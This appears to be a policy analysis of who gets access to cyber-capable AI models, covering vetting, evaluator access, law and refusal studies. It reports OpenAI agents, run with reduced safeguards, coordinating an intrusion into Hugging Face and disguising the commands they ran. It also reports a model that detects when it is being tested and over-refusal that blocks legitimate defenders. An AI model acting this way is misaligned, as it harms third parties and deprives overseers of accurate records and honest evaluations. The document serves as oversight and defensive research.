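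### The action plan and the defender's window

OpenAI defended its wider programme in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), an action plan with five aims: to widen access for defenders, coordinate with governments and other companies, protect the models from theft, monitor how people use them, and help ordinary people protect themselves. OpenAI calls this combination "controlled acceleration".

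In its plan, OpenAI rejects limiting such models to a very small group of partners, though it does not name Anthropic. It expects other developers to reach similar capabilities whatever it does, and says criminals can already cause real harm with mid-range models. The organisations that need protection include state governments, water companies and small hospitals. If attackers will soon have good tools anyway, a hospital that has to wait for access loses time it could have used to prepare.

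Many hospitals and school districts can't operate an advanced model even if OpenAI approves them. OpenAI plans to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that run security for many clients. In August it extended access to more security companies through a partner programme, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). TechInformed points out that using intermediaries shifts some responsibility for oversight onto them. A company that protects a hundred hospitals is also an attractive target, because an attacker who takes it over may reach all of them.

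By autumn OpenAI had made timing its central argument. In the blueprint of 21 October, OpenAI describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before advanced attacking capabilities become widely available. It argues, roughly, that a few companies control the most capable models and can choose who uses them, but that other developers will catch up, perhaps within months. Vetted defenders should therefore use the best models now to repair as many flaws as they can before attackers find them. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, hosting companies and users of AI to secure their systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that makes a similar appeal, so the two companies agree that defenders have limited time, even though they chose different groups to receive access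 to their models.

The argument depends on repairs reaching real systems before defenders lose their head start, and some evidence suggests that repairs are slow. Exame reports that Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits help open-source developers, had 1,995 findings across 68 software projects by 25 October. The participants had written 679 repairs, and the developers had accepted 466, fewer than one for every four findings. Some findings may be harmless, so the backlog of real flaws may be smaller than these figures suggest. But an accepted repair protects a system only once it is installed. Trail of Bits separately found 21 cases in which accepted changes had broken something, out of more than 130 changes. It says none broke a security protection, but developers still have good reason to check each repair before accepting it.

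These figures weaken the case for simply giving more people tools that find flaws. Baloo says reports of AI-generated findings have overwhelmed open-source developers, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was taking a month off from reviewing them. More access would help mainly if defenders also used it to check and repair flaws. Brockman says OpenAI wants to avoid producing more findings for people to check, and that its security team wants to shorten the time from discovery to repair.

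Vetted access has produced some useful results. The EU's cyber agency ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and the developers have fixed all four, according to OpenAI. ENISA and CERT-EU also carried out a wider review using several companies' models, in which software maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. Poland's national response team found six flaws in MikroTik's router software using OpenAI's models, and MikroTik released fixes. OpenAI chose which successes to publish, and none of them shows how much a public model would have found. Still, these government teams had the staff to test what the models reported, and trusted-access programmes are designed for roughly this kind of user.

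Brockman's own example, however, suggests that strictly limiting access to the strongest models hinders most organisations less than it hinders people who write exploits to test repairs. He asked a public OpenAI product to examine his personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and repaired them over the next hour. The site was simple and many of the issues were probably not exploitable by themselves, but the whole job needed no special access, and most organisations have plenty of this routine work to do.

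A provider can also find flaws itself and share the fixes. The Vanguard USA reports that an OpenAI researcher said in November that the company was devoting much of its computing power to doing this for open-source software, free of charge. This could help users of that software without giving anyone access to the model, but it would do little for private systems that OpenAI can't examine.

OpenAI's own models carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face while being tested with reduced safeguards, so vetting customers would not have prevented it. The blueprint draws on that incident in calling for stronger safety and security standards to address this risk.

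### The government restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic paused the rollout of both models, which according to R Street shut out all users, including American defenders. R Street doesn't explain why everyone lost access, but one likely reason is that large companies employ people of many nationalities, and a provider can't easily tell which employee is using the model. On 22 June, Axios described Anthropic as still "in limbo" with the government.

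Some people who disliked heavy regulation supported the restriction in principle. Dean Ball reported in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that, a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, seemed to accept that a model with Mythos's capabilities needed some sort of staggered release. Ball had argued that officials were wrong to play down catastrophic risks, but he also feared that they would panic and overregulate.

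The government later partly lifted the restrictions. Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* in August that officials often reverse parts of such measures but usually leave some of them in place. He accepts that AI poses real risks to national security, but worries that a series of hurried restrictions could leave intelligence agencies and political appointees in control of the best models.

The episode showed that defenders who rely on hosted models can lose access because of a government decision. Anthropic had spent two months choosing organisations it trusted, and the decision overrode those choices. Nationality was also a poor test of who would misuse a model, since it excluded allied defenders and let in American criminals. OpenAI, by contrast, has given its cyber models to ENISA, to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and to a ministry in Ukraine. All of them would lose access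 if the government applied the June rule to OpenAI.

Baloo, like Wright at Red Hat, treats reliance on a few AI providers as a risk in its own right. The accountant's employer could reduce that risk by keeping a weaker model on its own machines and practising with it.

### Baloo's case against gating

Baloo thinks policymakers wrongly assume that attackers and defenders start from similar positions. Defenders are short of money, staff and time, and may have to justify each new tool to a purchasing department, whereas attackers can usually switch to another tool. A restriction that takes a model from both sides may therefore hurt defenders more. It may hurt small companies and public bodies most, because large companies can hire people to make up for the missing model. She offers no measurements, but her reasoning is plausible, particularly for teams that hoped to use AI because they couldn't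 hire.

She would also judge each model by whether its total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage it gives attackers. Whether a model could help an attacker is a poor test, because almost any security tool could. Her example is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw it has discovered or keep it secret for its own use. Officials weigh what they would gain from secrecy against the harm if an adversary found the same flaw.

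Baloo cites the US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s as a warning, since in her view they mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with the published mathematics could write an encryption program, whereas an outsider can't rebuild a hosted model from a research paper. Encryption also protects data in its ordinary use, unlike a working exploit. But the comparison gets stronger as rival models catch up, because restricting a model then keeps less from attackers but just as much from defenders.

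OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for essential services and organisations with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* says that many of these defenders have limited staff and budgets and look after complex, ageing systems. Subsidies and intermediaries may narrow the gap between large and small organisations, but they don't help a defender OpenAI declines to approve.

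Complaints have continued even as access has widened. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, some researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

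Proposals for "controlled capability allocation" address such complaints by replacing blanket refusal with decisions about which capabilities each user should have. OpenAI's tiers already do this to some extent. The difficulty is defining the tiers so that ordinary defensive work doesn't require the highest one.

### Saxe's alternative: open the gate and watch

Joshua Saxe, who has worked in computer security for many years, would keep the strongest models on their providers' computers but let almost anyone use them. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) proposes monitoring use, detecting abuse and responding to it quickly. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he fears that democracies will otherwise come to depend on Chinese ones.

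Saxe's main reason is that defenders were already losing. When his employers paid professional testers to attack them, he says, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. Skilled attackers therefore have little to gain from new flaws, while defenders have much to gain from a tool that can work through years of neglected problems. These include administrators' pages left open to the internet, accounts with too many permissions and outdated software. Defenders also outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it.

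As evidence, Saxe says in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that he saw no sign of a surge in successful attacks. AI tools should have caused one if a shortage of undiscovered flaws had been holding attackers back. Some intrusions go unnoticed, but he argues that a real surge would have been visible. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November has since weakened this evidence, but the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, which fits Saxe's view of where defenders should direct their efforts.

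Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the providers can monitor and block users. Some attackers have used hosted models anyway, including those who used Claude for the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Monitoring revealed that campaign, but only after the attackers had begun using Claude against their targets.

Saxe and OpenAI both want monitored models on the provider's computers, but OpenAI checks users before giving them the riskier capabilities, while Saxe relies mainly on catching abuse afterwards. His approach seems reasonable for an attack that needs the model's help for several days, because the provider has time to notice and close the account. It is much weaker if one answer contains a working exploit, because the attacker can save the answer and still have it after the account is closed. The best rule may therefore depend on the task,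 with open access for reading logs and reviewing code, and prior checks for writing exploits against unpatched flaws.

Vetting users in advance does harm that is harder to see, because it can exclude people who have no employer to vouch for them and no record of defending anything important. Saxe wants students, hobbyists and junior engineers, some of whom are in that position, to have the strongest models too. He recalls that academics, including graduate students, laid the foundations of fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail. He says people raised fears about fuzzing and about Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made attack tools, but defenders benefited from both. However, Metasploit needs a person to choose and aim each attack, while newer AI agents can do more of that themselves. Saxe accepts that locking down a model might someday make sense,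 and says he will support doing so if the evidence justifies it.

### What a defender can see, and what happens after a refusal

Neither company's programme gives defenders much insight into how its models work. Approved OpenAI customers get fewer refusals and can read a description of each access level, with examples of what it permits. Glasswing members get valuable access to a model that others can't use, but access doesn't by itself explain any of the model's verdicts.

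The programmes make defenders more visible to the providers. OpenAI says that access to its permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's requests. OpenAI needs some record to detect misuse, but a SOC's requests may contain stolen files, employees' emails and descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses, which would tell an attacker a lot. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has increased monitoring and has the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work. Customers can still refuse to let OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak activity.

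A user without special access sees only a short notice when OpenAI blocks a request. In OpenAI's example, the notice says that the company flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing the request and links to the application for Trusted Access. It doesn't say what caused the flag. An analyst who attached a long log would have to guess whether the question or one of the attacker's commands in the log caused it.

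Appeals get even less attention. OpenAI's announcements from February to May explain who the programme is for, but not how a rejected applicant could challenge the decision. The April action plan says that OpenAI may lower a customer's tier, demand new proof of identity or remove access altogether, but it gives no procedure for appealing these decisions. The accounts of Glasswing by Axios, Scott and R Street describe companies that Anthropic selected and don't mention a way for others to contest their exclusion.

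The companies' checks will sometimes be wrong. A freelance tester with a short work history may look like an impostor, and a customer who handles malware all day may look like a criminal to a monitoring system. If OpenAI removed such a customer's access in the middle of an incident, an appeal that took a week would come too late. A useful appeals process would need a stated reason for the decision, a person who could reverse it within hours, and access to lower-risk functions in the meantime.

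## The view that independent examiners should see what customers cannot

Defenders approved by OpenAI or Anthropic still have to take the company's word for most of what it says about its models. Attackers would also read anything the company published. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping some safety information private. Anthropic's answer is to show the information to outside evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. For example, an examiner could study exactly what triggers a screening classifier but publish only how often it blocks legitimate requests, because knowing the triggers would help attackers get around it.

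Ball makes the political case for independent inspection in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote it after the Mythos announcement, which convinced him that governments could no longer leave AI companies alone. But he thinks nationalising them would cut them off from private capital and from the foreign researchers who make up as much as half of their research staff. He also opposes a licensing agency like the one that approves drugs in the US, because he thinks the risks of AI are too varied for one agency to handle and that the agency would have too much power. He wants private organisations to inspect the biggest developers and check whether their safeguards work as claimed, while the government sets a national transparency standard and pays for specialised security tests. His objection about the variety of risks is weaker against an agency that deals only with cyber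 risks, and he doesn't explain who would pay the inspectors.

Inspectors need good tests as well as access. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports that researchers reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, and found that many had unclear definitions or weak methods. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, add that the tests come from the same industry as the models and are subject to the same competitive pressures. Giving outsiders access doesn't solve this problem if they use the industry's own tests.

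### A simulated attack on a company network

Most defenders couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but the British government's AI Security Institute tested it and published the results within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time in expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for staging attacks.

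One range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack such equipment.

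If the ten attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before.

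The test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The testers also told it to attack and gave it network access. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside, and says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

The ranges left out roughly the work that a SOC does. If an attacker used the accountant's password to sign in at three in the morning, the sign-in might raise an alert, and someone might close the account before the attacker's next step. With a competent SOC watching, the success rate might fall to almost nothing, or it might barely change if the attack took minutes and the analysts took hours. The institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response and software that watches each machine for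 suspicious activity, which should help to settle how much a SOC lowers the success rate.

### Does a test of attack tell a defender anything?

Defenders can use the institute's test of Mythos to decide what to fix first. The institute recommends regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging, because Mythos did well against systems without them. The test also matters for budgets, because Mythos made more progress the more text the institute let it process, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Willison (2026) quotes the software writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them. This may be too pessimistic, since many organisations can share the cost of checking software they all use.

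However, the test provides almost no evidence of whether the model would be reliable in a SOC. Knowing how to take over a network may help a model recognise an attack, but the test doesn't measure how often the model would miss a real attack or raise a false alarm.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* and the study by Tsegai and colleagues tested defensive work, but on models and common agent designs rather than vendors' finished products. As outside examiners, ENISA and CERT-EU reviewed the use of models for another defensive task, finding flaws in software. Maintainers confirmed nearly all the issues they assessed, but that doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. To measure that, ENISA would need software whose flaws it already knew but the models didn't.

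An examiner could run, say, 50 attacks on a defended practice network, or range, amid a realistic amount of ordinary activity, with a commercial triage agent handling the alerts. The examiner could then count both the attacks the agent missed and the harmless alerts it passed on. Repeating the exercise with the provider's guardrails switched off would show how much of the failure came from refusals. The AI Security Institute's planned ranges would supply much of the equipment, though the institute wants them for measuring attackers.

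Even a realistic test may mislead if the model recognises it as a test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time. Such a model might search more carefully during a test than in normal operation, so buyers would still have to check a sample of the alerts it closes in real use.

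### What three researchers learned in six days

The examination of OpenAI's agents after the July intrusion at Hugging Face avoided some of these problems because it looked at what the models had done. OpenAI promised on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would publish the terms of their work along with their findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains both. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

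OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first said, in July, that the models were trying to get the solutions to a security test. The three outside researchers added detail to that account and also changed the explanation, concluding that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

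In roughly 7% of the records, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but their automated search missed some. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered records afterwards. A SOC that relies on an agent's logs should therefore keep them where the agent has no permission to write, and record commands with software the agent can't reach.

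The examiners worked under tight restrictions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. It also left out everything after 13 July, including the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important parts of the incident, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

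OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check how much the worry softened the wording.

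The planned visit was also too short. OpenAI had scheduled two days and supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set of records. Ajeya Cotra of METR told reporters that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR would have published a less accurate account.

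The researchers couldn't run the internal model that had done most of the work, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own staff, so they couldn't change one condition at a time to see what caused the behaviour. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the incident, do much of the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous". In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader pointed to a case where an analysis agent described a deceptive change submitted to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. SOCs that use one model to check another run a similar risk.

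OpenAI's screening classifiers also hindered the team until the company provided a version of the model without them. METR calls this "crucial for our work". This is useful for defenders to know because professional investigators ran into the same kind of guardrail even with the provider's full support.

Some readers in that discussion said the work wasn't independent at all, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite METR again. Others replied that it was much better than an account from OpenAI alone. The second group seems right about the findings, many of which were embarrassing for OpenAI. The first group has a good point about the scope, because redactions at least leave a trace in the report, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what METR would have found by asking the questions it wasn't allowed to ask.

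### Evaluators inside the companies

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said it wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so such investigations would be needed regularly. Evaluators embedded in the company all year could start at once, whereas a team that had to negotiate access after each incident would probably be slow.

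Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block the team's reports and can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in August.

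Another evaluator, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a consultancy, to work as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's choice of Accenture is also hard to reconcile with its own requirement that evaluators be financially and operationally independent.

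Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely entirely on the first team's judgement or its relationship with the company. Findings from confidential records are much harder for others to reproduce.

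OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, an evaluator with a company laptop may learn little from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

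Giving examiners more access also gives attackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models mounted a sustained attack on it in May. A small non-profit probably has weaker security than the companies it examines. Anthropic's decision to have METR work on company equipment may reduce this risk, and it would be sensible for other providers to do the same.

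For a SOC, embedded evaluators would mainly assess dangers, such as whether an agent might exceed its permissions or hide what it did. These dangers matter when the agent can disable accounts. But METR specialises in catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's announcement includes no promise of tests for alert triage or false refusals, so security customers would have to ask for them.

### What the law requires

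All of these arrangements are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some disclosure mandatory. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and to show regulators the documents on request. Providers must also give companies that build the model into their own products a separate set of documents on its capabilities and limits. These include the model's maximum input length, which would help a security vendor check whether it can read a whole night's logs. They don't have to include false-refusal rates or error rates on security tasks, which defenders might expect to see. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data. Most free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

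The company that buys a finished security product has no right under Article 53 to the documents its vendor receives. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would help it more, because makers of those systems will have to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, count as high-risk, but Recital 55, which explains how to read that rule, excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A water company's AI intrusion detector therefore wouldn't become high-risk by this route, and its maker wouldn't have to state how accurate it is. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, such as a detector built only for an intelligence agency.

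Unlike METR, the European Commission can use the Act to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission has already hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human control, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026). It might also use its power of access to examine how a model behaves when defenders rely on it, although its main concern is systemic risk.

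In the United States, Illinois passed an audit law, SB 315, in 2026. Its audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. A draft federal bill published in June would also have auditors judge whether the developer's measures are adequate, and a federal agency would license the auditors. The draft didn't force companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to one of its sponsors said the final bill would. That would make a difference in cases like Astra's. Rodriguez says testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

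California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help a buyer find out who an auditor is, but not whether the auditor saw enough. In December 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, voluntary guidance on using AI in cyber defence, protecting AI systems and defending against AI-assisted attacks. Organisations can use it to decide what to ask a vendor, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to answer.

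Two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents, compel documents and testimony, and work with groups such as METR. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, notes that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have trade secrets. An investigator with the power to compel documents could have demanded OpenAI's records from after 13 July.

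## Do safety restrictions hinder defenders more than attackers?

METR studied what OpenAI's agents did during the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The public argument about guardrails has focused more on hosted models' later refusal to help Hugging Face work out what the agents had done.

### The lockout at Hugging Face

The agents' recorded actions run from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and says the links between several alerts revealed the intrusion, which may make the detection sound quicker than it was. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), summarising Hugging Face's longer account of 27 July, reports that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but that nothing combined them or gave them a high enough priority at the time.

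The team then had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, too many to read by hand, so it first sent the log to leading hosted models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control compromised machines. Hugging Face wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

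The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the agents did in hours what usually takes days. The log, which contained the stolen credentials, also stayed inside the company.

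Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis, meaning reconstructing what the intruder did, but some news coverage gave the model a bigger role. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) said the company used it to "detect the attack", and a Reuters report carried by CNA said the company used it to "rein in a rogue agent". SC Media's headline, *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, matches Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face doesn't name the model that sorted its alerts, and the containment steps it lists are ordinary security work, such as closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI's account is a little vaguer, saying that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models" before the two companies made contact.

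The difference matters because Hugging Face would have needed a model much more urgently to stop the attack than to explain it. Hugging Face doesn't say that the blocked requests gave the intruder any extra time. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says that switching models delayed the response, but nobody has published how long the delay was. A delay in the analysis alone could still do harm, since a company may not know which stolen credentials to cancel until it has read the log.

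Hugging Face didn't name the hosted models in its first disclosure. According to noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. If Anthropic's models were the only ones that blocked the analysis, joining OpenAI's programme earlier wouldn't have removed those guardrails, though it might have given the team another hosted model to try.

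On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't yet know what model the attacker had used. It pointed out that guardrails had blocked its own work, while no usage policy bound the attacker. The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models running with reduced safeguards, and ordinary criminals can't get a hosted model in that condition. The incident is good evidence that guardrails can hinder a defender, but almost no evidence of how much they hinder attackers.

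Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further on X, writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions". According to Forlini, David Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face also advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, which is sensible whoever is right about the guardrails. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on a real attacker's files.

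### A study of student defenders

One incident can't show how often false refusals happen. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) was the first study of refusals in a real defence exercise. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working systems against professional attackers. Each conversation was one request and one answer. The students had permission to defend the systems, so the researchers counted every refusal as false.

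The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The researchers also looked for eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for phrases suggesting that the user had permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise).

| Requests compared | Refusal rate | Approximate number of requests |
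|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 130 |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% | 2,260 |
| With both attack vocabulary and a claim | 50.0% | 10 |
| With attack vocabulary but no claim | 28.7% | 110 |

The paper gives only refusal rates, but the group sizes can be calculated from them. If a share p of the requests contained attack vocabulary, then 30.5p + 11.2(1 − p) must equal the overall rate of 12.2, so p is about 0.05. The 50% in the table therefore comes from roughly five refusals in ten requests.

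By the same arithmetic, about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none of the eleven words. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) contains better evidence that the models responded to something broader than vocabulary, although it calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. A program that used only attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. Telling analysts to avoid the word "exploit" would therefore probably prevent few refusals.

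The refusal rate also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis. Campbell says the models were somewhat more likely to help when the user described an attack already under way, but he gives no figure. He also says this effect disappeared if the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

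To test whether claims of authorisation caused refusals, the researchers had a language model remove those claims from the requests. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 29 refusals to about 18. The paper doesn't report results from resending the original requests unchanged. Models often respond differently to the same request, so some of the 11 extra answers may be due to this variation rather than the rewriting.

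### How reliable the figures are

All three models date from 2024. Providers have since retrained their models and placed screening classifiers around them, so a SOC can't tell from these figures how often the models it uses now will refuse.

The labels are a more serious problem. Software marked an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases. The list included clear refusals such as "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious", "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. If a student asked about a strange file and the model explained in detail why it was potentially malicious, the software would have recorded a refusal. This mistake is most likely for requests about malware and exploits, and for hardening advice that warns of "potentially dangerous" settings. It could account for part of the difference between tasks and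 part of the apparent effect of attack vocabulary.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the software had marked 50%, and they concluded that the published refusal rates are upper limits. The check doesn't quite support that conclusion. The software and the researchers agreed on 80% of the responses, so the software must have wrongly marked 35 as refusals and missed 5 real ones. If it made errors at the same rates across the whole study, about 100 of the 291 recorded refusals were wrongly marked, but the software also missed about 100 refusals among the other 2,099 responses, so the corrected total would barely change.

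This correction is rough because the 200 answers aren't representative of the whole collection. The software marked half of them as refusals, compared with only 12.2% overall. Still, the correction suggests that the overall rate is more reliable than the comparisons between groups. About a third of the recorded refusals are in doubt, so the results for a group of ten or even 120 requests could change considerably after proper labelling.

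It is also unclear what the 12.2% includes. According to the paper, it combines outright refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to use. Campbell's article says that outright refusals alone made up 12.2% and that the vague answers were additional. The published list of phrases would miss a vague answer that contained no apology or warning, so the study probably undercounts vague answers.

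The paper calls the requests with and without attack vocabulary "semantically equivalent", but does not describe matching individual requests to each other. A student who wrote "payload" may also have been asking for something riskier. The rewriting experiment came closer to a matched comparison, but it removed claims of authorisation and deliberately kept the attack words.

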